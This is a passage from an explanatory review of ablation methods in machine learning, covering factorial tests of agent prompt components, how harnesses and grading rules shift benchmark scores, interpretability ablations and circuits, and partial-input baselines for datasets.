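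This matters particularly for S and X, which run the same check on the same files and so could easily be redundant, like the glossary and the lookup. The relevant comparison is +0.002, but that figure combines the interaction of S and X with that of R and M, and a negative value for one could have cancelled a positive value for the other. Ho and colleagues chose a factorial design partly because removing components one at a time can't reveal that R and S help only in combination. Their eight runs can't establish that either, unless we assume that X and M don't interact.

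Main effects are safer to interpret, because each is confounded only with the three-way interaction of the other components (r = s·x·m), which experimenters usually assume is small. Ho and colleagues also ran one version outside the fraction, with S, X and M on. The main effects alone predict a score of 0.923 for it, and it scored 0.911, a difference well within the variation between runs. One extra version is a weak test, but running a few combinations from the missing half is an easy way to check for large interactions.

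A component's effect can also depend on the conditions under which it is tested. When Ho and colleagues repeated the eight-run design on OpenFOAM, a simulator of fluid flow, S had a main effect of +0.168 and the other three components had effects close to zero. S had shown no benefit in their eight GEOS combinations, but the bare agent already scored 0.910 on those tasks, which left little for a final check to improve. Each version was run only once on OpenFOAM, but an effect of that size is hard to explain by chance, since all four versions with S scored at least 0.835 and none of those without it scored above 0.697.

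### Five components of an agent

Much of the current interest in interactions comes from language-model agents, which developers assemble from many optional parts. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five of them:

- planning, an instruction to work out a strategy before each action
- tool use, a set of commands for searching, looking up keywords and submitting an answer
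- memory, an instruction to keep track of the facts found so far
- structured reasoning, a format for setting out evidence and conclusions
- reflection, an instruction to assess progress after each step

Each component is a block of a few hundred characters in the prompt. "Memory" is only a request to keep notes, so the results may not apply to agents with a separate memory store.

The main experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The score, F1, measures the overlap between the words in the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. The table gives each component's effect in four settings. The first three columns are calculated from the scores Liu reports for individual versions, all with a single seed.

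| Component | Added to the bare model | Added to tool use alone | Added last, to the other four | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.237 | – | +0.183 | +0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.052 | −0.067 | +0.068 | +0.028 |
| Reflection | +0.003 | −0.072 | 0.000 | +0.004 |
| Memory | +0.028 | −0.104 | −0.044 | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.037 | −0.080 | −0.003 | −0.029 |

Tool use is clearly the most valuable component, but these figures probably exaggerate its value. The tool-use text includes the command for submitting an answer, so a version without it may fail even when the model reaches the correct answer. Structured reasoning and memory each help the bare model but hurt a model that has only tool use. Planning has the most consistent effect of the remaining components, lowering the score in 15 of the 16 settings.

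With this seed, tool use alone scored 0.284, higher than any of the 15 versions that added something to it. Liu then ran 16 of the versions with ten seeds. Tool use alone averaged 0.233, compared with 0.177 for the full agent, and scored higher with eight of the ten seeds (p = 0.023). None of the ten larger versions in the published comparison averaged more than tool use alone, and six scored significantly lower before correction for multiple tests.

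Liu also points out that in every setting, the best of the smaller versions matched or beat the full agent, but this is weaker evidence. If all 16 versions with the tool were equally good, one of the 15 smaller ones would come top 15 times out of 16 by luck. The repeated runs avoid this problem because they compare two particular versions over new seeds. When Liu left out the seed that had first suggested the pattern, the difference between the tool alone and the full agent was still only just significant (p = 0.046).

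It isn't clear why the extra components hurt. Liu argues that prompt length is not the cause, because versions padded with meaningless text scored only 0.02 to 0.03, compared with about 0.18 to 0.20 for versions with real components. But the padded versions scored about as badly as versions without the tool, so the comparison may mainly measure the loss of the tool. Adding the padding to an otherwise unchanged tool-using agent would be more informative. When Liu paraphrased the prompts, tool use alone still beat the full agent in all three wordings, but the ranking of the six versions tested changed considerably, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.49.

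On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same model did best with tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, solving 43% of the problems. It solved 22% with tool use alone and 24% with all five components. Planning lowered the score most, from 42% to 24% when added to the other four components.

Developers often choose components by greedy selection, a shortcut in which they add whichever component helps most and stop when none helps. This fails when two components help only together, as in the example of the tool and the instruction. Liu claims that it also fails on GSM8K, because no single addition improves on tool use alone. But in the published scores, adding reflection to tool use raises accuracy from 22% to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 43%, the best result of all, so greedy selection would apparently have worked.

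The pattern on HotpotQA reversed with a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. Tool use alone scored 0.369, and 14 of the 15 versions that added other components to it scored higher. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the small model's score by 0.072 but raised the large model's by the same amount, to 0.441. The full agent scored 0.372, almost the same as tool use alone. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, tool use alone and the full agent also scored about the same, at 0.396 and 0.398.

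A plausible explanation is that a stronger model can follow several instructions at once without losing track of the question. The evidence is thin, though. All the results for the larger models come from one seed and 100 questions, the 70-billion-parameter model ran with reduced-precision parameters, and its full agent wasn't significantly worse than its best version (p = 0.13). Given the reversal, developers still have reason to repeat the ablation after changing the model, because a component that was harmful before may now be useful.

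### A good fit can hide changes of sign

Liu concludes from the small model's HotpotQA scores that "practitioners can assess component value independently", but also that whether a component helps or hurts depends on what is already there. These conclusions seem to contradict each other.

The first conclusion rests on a main-effects model, which predicts the score of each version by adding a fixed amount for each component:

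v(S) ≈ c + the sum of w(i) over the components i in S.

This model explains 91.6% of the variance among the 32 scores. Adding a term for each of the ten pairs of components raises the figure only to 93.7% and makes predictions worse. When Liu predicted each version's score from the other 31, the simpler model explained 87% of the variance and the larger one 75%. The larger model fits 16 numbers to 32 noisy scores, so it evidently fits a lot of the noise.

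But most of that good fit comes from one component, the tool. Versions with the tool average 0.204 and those without it 0.043, and this difference alone explains 86% of the variance. The other four main effects together explain about 5.5%, leaving about 8.4% unexplained. That corresponds to a typical prediction error of 0.025, which is larger than the average effects of structured reasoning (0.012) and reflection (0.006). Either component could therefore help in one version and hurt in another. Structured reasoning does so in the single-seed scores, where it helps in 11 settings and hurts in five.

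Even without noise, a main-effects model can fit the scores well and still miss an interaction between components. Suppose a tool always adds 20 points, and two other components each add three points alone but add nothing together. Over the eight combinations, a main-effects model explains 98% of the variance. But it estimates zero effect for each of the other two components, although each raises the score by three points when the other is absent and lowers it by three when the other is present.

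Not every change of sign in the data is real. In Liu's example, structured reasoning lowers the score by 0.068 when added to the tool alone, but raises it by 0.094 when added to the tool, planning and reflection together. The second figure depends on a version that scored 0.254 with the first seed but averaged only 0.170 over ten. Most of the 20 largest violations of diminishing returns involve a change of sign, and Liu reports that none of the 20 is significant after correcting for the 325 comparisons.

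The ten-seed averages give better evidence for one interaction. Reflection lowers the score from 0.233 to 0.193 when added to the tool alone, but raises it from 0.215 to 0.220 when structured reasoning is also present. The interaction is therefore +0.045, about two standard errors from zero if the four averages are independent. The estimate from the first seed alone was +0.126, which was probably too high.

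The single-seed data also contain a three-way interaction. The interaction between structured reasoning and reflection is −0.048 without the tool and, as just mentioned, +0.126 with it. The difference is about 0.175 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.352), almost as large as the tool's Shapley value. On GSM8K the same three-way interaction was close to zero. The 0.175 estimate may well shrink with more seeds, but if the true value is anywhere near it, a fractional design that assumed no three-way interaction would give misleading main effects.

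### Models and harnesses

A developer who buys access to a language model still has to choose a harness, the software through which the model reads files, calls tools and takes actions. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested in *ShellBench* how much that choice matters for everyday requests, such as arranging an appointment or checking a bill. They wrote 100 tasks based on common requests in a collection of more than 10 million from users of AI assistants. In November 2026 they ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task. They left out one pairing of model and harness because it would have required modifying the harness, which left 59 pairings and 53,100 runs.

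Averaged over harnesses, the models passed between 18.8% and 62.5% of attempts. Averaged over the 11 models that ran everywhere, the harnesses ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%. It would be easy to conclude that the harness hardly matters, but the figures for individual models show otherwise:

| Model | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 55.4 |
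| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 48.7 | 56.0 | 44.6 | 49.4 | 38.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.4 | 35.9 | 36.9 | 37.4 | 41.9 |

In the Claude Code harness, Muse Wonder Full scored 9.2 points below its own average, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 4 points above its own. Gains and losses like these largely cancel out in the harness averages. They can also change which model scores higher. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in the Pi harness but lost to it by 7.6 in Claude Code.

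Koc and colleagues found that the choice of model accounts for 95.7% of the variance in pass rates, the harness for 0.4%, and their interaction (together with random error) for 4.0%. As in the study of five components, the other factors look negligible because one varies so widely. The weakest models pass about one attempt in five, and few buyers would be choosing between those and the leaders. Among the five highest-scoring models, the choice of model accounts for 65.6% of the variance, the harness for 16.5%, and the interaction and random error for about 18%.

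A harness is a bundle of components, including its own prompt, tools and rules for managing long conversations. Koc and colleagues changed the whole bundle at once, so we can't tell from their results which component caused a difference. The largest difference was Muse Wonder Full's loss in Claude Code, where 18.9% of its runs failed every criterion of their task, compared with 0.4% or less in the other four harnesses. The researchers treat these runs as having left no files behind, so much of the loss may come from some incompatibility that stops the model from saving its work, rather than from poorer judgement about the tasks.

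### How marking changes a component's effect

The measured effect of a component also depends on how the experimenter grades the answers. In one ShellBench task, a user asks for one restaurant where she and three friends can have dinner that night, and for a short note naming the files behind the decision on budget and timing. The model has to search 180 files, including an old web page that lists a restaurant as open and a recent email that says it is closed for a private event. It also has to allow for two allergies, a usual budget and the user's need to be back online by 8:45.

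The model chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Another 331 met every criterion except naming the files, and each received the same mark as a recommendation for a closed restaurant would have. Leaving out the file names is a real failure because the user asked for them, but most people would care more about the restaurant than the citations. The 29% pass rate is therefore a poor measure of how often the assistant would have been useful here.

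The harness affected this failure too. With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts in Codex failed only because they didn't name the required files, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues rescored the benchmark without the criteria about naming sources and avoiding outdated information, Codex rose from fourth to first among the harnesses and OpenClaw fell from first to fourth.

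Six of the study's authors, including its lead author, help maintain OpenClaw. They disclose this on the title page and also published the rescored ranking, which is unfavourable to their project. Still, the order of the leading harnesses deserves little weight, because OpenClaw's original lead over Pi was 0.01 percentage points, which is smaller than the effect of the rubric.

ShellBench passes an attempt only if it meets every criterion, and this scoring rule can create an interaction by itself. Suppose a task has two criteria, and the model has an independent 50% chance of meeting each. One component raises the chance of meeting the first to 90%, and another does the same for the second. The pass rate is 25% with neither component, 45% with either one alone and 81% with both. That is an interaction of +16 points, although neither component affects what the other does. Scoring the average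 share of criteria met would instead give 50%, 70%, 70% and 90%, with no interaction. Researchers who report that two components reinforce each other should therefore say which scoring rule they used.

### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

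In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, so comparing them directly changes two things at once. The full results separate the two:

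| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Switching from the Standard harness to the one that preserves reasoning adds about 80 points at low effort and 36 at maximum effort. Increasing the effort from low to maximum adds 45 points in the Standard harness and less than one in the other. This strong negative interaction may arise because effort and preserved reasoning are partly redundant, since a model that has lost its earlier reasoning must work things out again on every turn. But a score of 98% leaves almost no room for improvement, so some of the interaction would appear even if the two were not redundant.

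The comparison also can't separate the effects of preserved reasoning and compaction, because the second harness has both. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar gain for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from enabling the same two settings. Testing each setting alone would complete the four-way comparison and show whether the model needs both.

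ARC Prize now publishes scores from both harnesses and treats them as measures of different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that early news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% in the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, so the gap between the models under the same conditions is 55 points rather than 92.

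## Disabling parts of a model that is already trained

In a retraining ablation, the rest of the system can adapt to the loss of a component. Researchers can instead switch off one part of a trained network while it runs and leave the other parameters unchanged. Those parameters were trained with the part present, so the result shows what this particular model uses, not what the task requires. If switching off part of the complaint sorter's network lowers accuracy from 91% to 60%, a network trained without that part might still learn another way to reach 91%.

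This kind of ablation needs no training, so researchers can repeat it for thousands of parts. It is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. They distinguish between observing a network and intervening in it. Researchers can observe that a part is active whenever a complaint mentions a refund, but they have to intervene to test whether the model's answer depends on that part.

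The experiments below use transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token of the text and updates it in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and an MLP block processes each token separately. Every head and block adds its output to the token's list, a running total called the residual stream. From the final total, the model calculates a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

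### What to put in place of an output

Removing a component from a running network always means putting some value in place of its output, even if that value is zero. The effect of the component is the resulting change in expected loss:

Δ = E[loss with the output replaced] − E[loss of the intact model],

where E is the average over the inputs being studied. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure the loss against the intact model's own predictions rather than the correct answers. That works well for finding out what a model uses. It is less suitable for studying errors, because if removing a component corrects a wrong answer, their measure counts the change as damage.

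Four replacements are common:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of reference inputs.
- Resample ablation uses the component's output on another, randomly chosen input.
- Optimal ablation uses the constant that gives the lowest expected loss, which a program searches for by gradient descent.

Zero is an arbitrary replacement for a component's output, and it can cause errors of its own. Suppose a component outputs 9 for half of all inputs and 11 for the rest, and the next step subtracts 10, so the network's answer is −1 or +1. Setting the output to zero makes the answer always −10, and the average squared error is (81 + 121)/2 = 101. Setting it to its average of 10 makes the answer always 0, and the error is 1. Losing the component's information about the input therefore accounts for only 1 of the 101. The other 100 comes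 from giving the next step a value far outside the range it normally receives.

The average can mislead too. Suppose another component outputs −1 and +1 equally often, and the next step squares the output. The result is always 1, so the sign doesn't matter. But mean ablation replaces the output with the average, 0, whose square is 0. This changes the result, which makes the sign look important.

| Replacement | Outputs 9 or 11, next step subtracts 10 | Outputs −1 or +1, next step squares |
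|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 1 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Resample | 2 | 0 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0 |

Resampling gives an error of 2 in the first example because half the time it inserts the value that belongs to the opposite answer.

Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm done by the replacement value "spoofing". All four methods delete all the information about the input in the component's output, so any differences between their results come from spoofing. Optimal ablation always gives the smallest effect of the four, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from individual constants, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it.

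The differences are large in real networks. Li and Janson measured the effects of attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the effect under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resample ablation. So about nine tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from spoofing.

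The smallest effect isn't always the most informative one, though. If every complaint in a test set belongs to billing, the optimal constant may push the sorter towards billing, and the ablation will show no loss. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) avoided a similar problem with averages in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which studies how GPT-2 small ends sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Mary and John visit a shop and John hands over a drink, for example, the right last word is "Mary". The giver's name always occurs twice, which helps the model find the answer, and an average over these sentences would preserve that information. The researchers therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Reports of an ablation should state both the replacement method and the inputs the replacement came from.

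### When other parts compensate

Wang and colleagues measured performance on these sentences by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from that of the right one, a difference that averaged 3.56. They identified three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output, then disabled all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The model can manage without those three heads but still needs to copy the name, so the 5% drop alone understates how much the copying matters.

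The glossary and the lookup step in the previous section were also redundant, but both were active all the time. Many of these backup heads change what they do when the name movers are missing, so an experimenter can't reliably find them by observing the intact model.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was responsible, since it trains a network to cope with missing signals. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They disabled its layers one at a time while it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later parts of the network restored about 70% of the lost logit. Sometimes another attention layer contributed more than before. Late MLP blocks that normally lower the logit of the most likely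 token also lowered it less. This second response hides the effect of the ablation too, although no component has taken over the disabled layer's work.

Researchers can measure compensation because the model's components add their outputs to the residual stream. They calculate a head's direct effect, which is how much the head itself adds to the correct token's logit, and compare it with how far the logit falls when they disable the head. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024), a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3.

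Rushing and Nanda disabled individual heads in several families of models while the models processed general text. They found compensation in many of the later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Possibly 30% of the compensation came from normalisation, a step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model calculates the logits. Disabling a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division magnifies whatever remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and disabling the head magnifies the rest by 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other head or block has changed its output. With zero ablation, this magnification can even raise the correct token's logit when the head was adding to it, so zero ablation can understate a component's importance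 as well as overstate it.

More recent work suggests that some apparent repair comes from processes that also run when nothing is disabled. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. The cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The correction grows and shrinks with the earlier layer's output, so disabling a layer should remove some of the next layer's opposition to it, which would look like repair. This can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small, however, because GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern.

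McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a small ablation effect as evidence that a component is unimportant, and suggest that more important components may be better protected by backups. Disabling a component together with its suspected backups is a better test, if the experimenter can find them all.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Researchers often study circuits, which are connected sets of components that produce some behaviour. When they make claims about circuits, they tend to conflate three properties that need different tests.

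A circuit is necessary if the model performs the task worse without it. To test this, researchers disable the circuit and compare the drop in performance with the drop from disabling the same number of randomly chosen components of the same type. The comparison is needed because disabling any large set of components does some damage. A circuit can fail the test because other parts of the model compensate for it.

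A circuit is sufficient if it can do the task without the rest of the network, so researchers test this by disabling everything else. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads that kept 87% of the logit difference when they disabled the other heads. But they left all the MLP blocks running, and the model couldn't do the task when they disabled every MLP block after the first layer. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only in combination with MLP blocks.

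A circuit can pass this test and still leave out parts that the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the task. An explanation that mentions only one of them is incomplete. Wang and colleagues tested for this by removing the same heads from their circuit and from the full model, and checking whether the two still performed alike. They did when the researchers removed random heads or whole classes of heads. But a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left a gap between the two of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup heads had matched the intact model more closely than the full 26-head circuit did, but it was easier to show that the simpler one was incomplete.

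A circuit is specific to a task if disabling it harms the model's performance on that task more than on others. A radio's power cord is necessary for receiving every station, so it isn't specific to any of them. To test for specificity, researchers have to disable the circuit and measure performance on other tasks, or disable other tasks' circuits and measure performance on this one.

### Circuits for six tasks

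In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested necessity and specificity in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the name task from GPT-2 small, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard. They also measured consistency, the extent to which the same parts matter across examples.

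For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every part of the network mattered and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that were in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They then set the outputs of those parts to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other examples. They did this separately for whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and for individual neurons inside the MLP blocks, using two methods of estimating importance, EAP-IG and RelP. They also repeated the tests with mean ablation.

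| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity, zero ablation | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Necessity, mean ablation | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Consistency here is the share of an example's own list that also belongs to the task's circuit. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses from disabling the circuit than from disabling a matched random set, as a fraction of its original accuracy. The specificity gap is the loss on a task, in percentage points, when its own circuit is disabled, minus the average loss when one of the other five tasks' circuits is disabled.

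Circuits made of whole components recur across examples but are barely specific to their task. On average, disabling another task's circuit hurts performance on a task almost as much as disabling the task's own. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but few of their neurons recur across examples. These conclusions hold under both zero and mean ablation, and the accuracy losses under the two methods correlate at 0.97 for components and at 0.80 or more for neurons. Li and Subramani didn't repeat the tests with resample or optimal ablation.

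The component circuits have low specificity partly because of what they contain. In Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG's top 10% included an average of 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, depending on the task. Disabling that many blocks should harm almost anything a model does. It also leaves too few blocks outside the circuit to make a random set with the same composition, so the necessity scores for these circuits are hard to interpret. The circuits from RelP overlap less and still have a small specificity gap, which supports the general conclusion, but disabling them did only slightly more harm than disabling random components.

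The neuron results don't have this problem. The average task circuit that EAP-IG found in Gemma 2 2B had about 2,200 of the model's 239,616 neurons, which leaves plenty of others for a matched set. There were still exceptions. For example, disabling the neuron circuit for the name task didn't change accuracy on that task.

Whole components are sometimes specific to one task too. When Li and Subramani compared pairs of tasks and disabled the components that belonged to addition but not to the other task, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. No other task showed such a clear separation.

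The estimation method can affect which circuit is found as much as the task does. Li and Subramani measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of parts in both, divided by the number in either. The component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks. Anyone who claims to have found "the circuit" for a task should therefore check whether another method finds it too. The models in the study were small and the answers short, so larger models or tasks with many steps could give different results.

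### Holding a component responsible for a failure

Suppose the complaint sorter keeps sending messages such as "I don't want a refund, I want my parcel" to billing instead of delivery. The engineers suspect an attention head that carries information from the word "refund" to the final token, where the model chooses a department. To justify concluding that the head causes the errors, they need to test the model with the head removed and with its correct output restored, and compare both results with those for a control component of equal size.

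The engineers first remove the head by replacing its output with its mean. On 200 such complaints, this raises the sorter's accuracy from 40% to 80%. (These figures are invented.) But the change might only have damaged the sorter so that it sends nearly everything to delivery, which is the right answer for all 200. The engineers can rule this out by checking that the altered sorter still sends real billing complaints to billing.

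Restoration starts from a pair of inputs, one that the model handles correctly and one that it doesn't. The engineers write a second version of each complaint without the clause about the refund, and check that the sorter sends it to delivery. They then run the original complaint, but replace the head's output at the final token with its output from the second version. If the sorter now chooses delivery, replacing this one output is enough to correct the error. They should also try the reverse, inserting the head's output from the original into the run on the second version, to see whether the error appears.

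This method adapts causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find where a language model stores facts. In causal tracing, researchers corrupt the subject of a sentence, restore one component's original output, and measure how much of the right answer's lost probability returns. The result depends on how they corrupt the subject. Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 XL. When they replaced the subject by optimal ablation, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the final token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. When they added random noise instead, as in the original method, the highest recovery for any five attention layers was 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with optimal ablation. Noise therefore greatly weakened the contrast between important and unimportant layers. The refund example avoids having to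 choose a corruption method by using two natural complaints, though they must differ only in the refund clause.

As a control, the engineers repeat the removal and restoration with other randomly chosen heads, preferably from the same layer and with the same kind of replacement. If disabling a random head also raises accuracy to nearly 80%, the suspected head has no special connection with the failure. If the engineers suspect a group of twelve heads, each control must also use twelve. Researchers need the same kind of control when they suppress a model's recognition of tests (covered in a later section).

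If the head passes all these tests, the engineers can say that it contributes to this failure in this trained model on this kind of complaint. A model trained with a different seed might make the same mistake through different heads.

If removing the head doesn't correct the error, the head may still have caused it, because a backup could be carrying the same information about the refund. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible in such a case is the one that has the effect in the intact network or those that compensate after its removal. The engineers should look at the intact network to explain errors that have already occurred, but they will also have to deal with the backups to prevent new ones.

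## Removing parts of the input

Researchers can also leave the system alone and remove part of its input. If a model still answers correctly without the information that the task is supposed to depend on, its score doesn't measure the intended skill. Suppose the complaint sorter also receives the address of the web page from which the customer wrote. If engineers can get 80% of complaints right from the address alone, a score of 91% with the full complaint says much less about reading than it seems to. (These figures are invented.)

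Researchers run this test in two ways. In a partial-input baseline, they train a new model on the reduced input, and its score shows how well that part of the input predicts the answers in the dataset. Alternatively, they withhold part of the input from a finished model at test time, which shows how well that model performs without it. Neither method shows what the finished model relies on when it has the whole input.

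### Guessing from the hypothesis

The best-known partial-input baselines date from 2018 and concern natural language inference, then a popular test of language understanding. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). The Stanford dataset SNLI contains about 550,000 such pairs. Crowd workers were given a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

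Two groups independently trained models on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise the question makes no sense, so a model should do no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time on SNLI. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports 69.0% accuracy for a neural network. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports 67.0% for a much simpler classifier that uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied texts, the simple classifier scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most common label.

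To find out which words gave the answers away, Poliak and colleagues calculated the share of each word's occurrences that came with each label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word).

"Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions, presumably because a worker can contradict almost any caption about an activity by saying the person is asleep. Hypotheses with "tall" were neutral 93% of the time, since the word adds a plausible detail that the caption doesn't mention. Entailed hypotheses often had more general words, such as "instrument" instead of "guitar". Length also helped predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis had nine tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.

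Some of these habits may have come from the workers' instructions. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of an entailed hypothesis and a sentence ending in "to catch a stick" as an example of a neutral one. Gururangan and colleagues found that "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailment in the finished dataset, and that clauses giving a purpose were typical of neutral hypotheses.

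They then split the SNLI test set into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. But a model that used only the same cues as the classifier would get almost every hard item wrong, so the full model was also using the premise a good deal. Other differences between the easy and hard items could explain part of the gap.

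Deleting the easy items can create new cues. If researchers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a cue for the neutral and entailed hypotheses that still contain it. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) instead uses the hypothesis-only baseline during training, where it helps the main model rely less on the cues.

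### Background knowledge and hidden cues

A high score from partial input isn't always a sign of a bad dataset. In one of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested, the hypotheses state properties of someone or something involved in an event. Their hypothesis-only model scored 86.6% on it, higher than the best published result for a full model (80.6%). It correctly judged that experts were sentient and that a campaign was not. Knowing such properties is part of understanding language, although it isn't inference from a premise. The score alone doesn't show whether the modelused this knowledge or picked up on crowd workers' habits, so someone has to examine the words or items behind it.

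A low score is no guarantee of a clean dataset either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by adding one meaningless code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F). Together the two words give away the label:

| Word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
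| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once, so neither word alone helps a model predict the label. A model that sees both words can get every item right without understanding the sentences.

Real data contain milder versions of this. Feng and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on SNLI hypotheses and got 70.1% of test items right. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, which is 15% fewer errors. For example, adding the word "camera" changed the model's answer for "The young boy is crying" from entailment to contradiction, probably because children in captions that mention a camera are usually smiling at it. A model with the full input can learn this pattern, which a hypothesis-only test can't detect.

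### Medical questions without their images

The same test is now common for models that answer medical questions about images. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, named after the medical journals JAMA and NEJM. Each question has a short case description and at least one image, such as a scan or a photograph of a rash. They also had clinicians pick out 175 NEJM questions that nobody should be able to answer without the image. Random guessing on these would score 20%. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five of the models.

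| Model | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | Image-dependent, with image | Image-dependent, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
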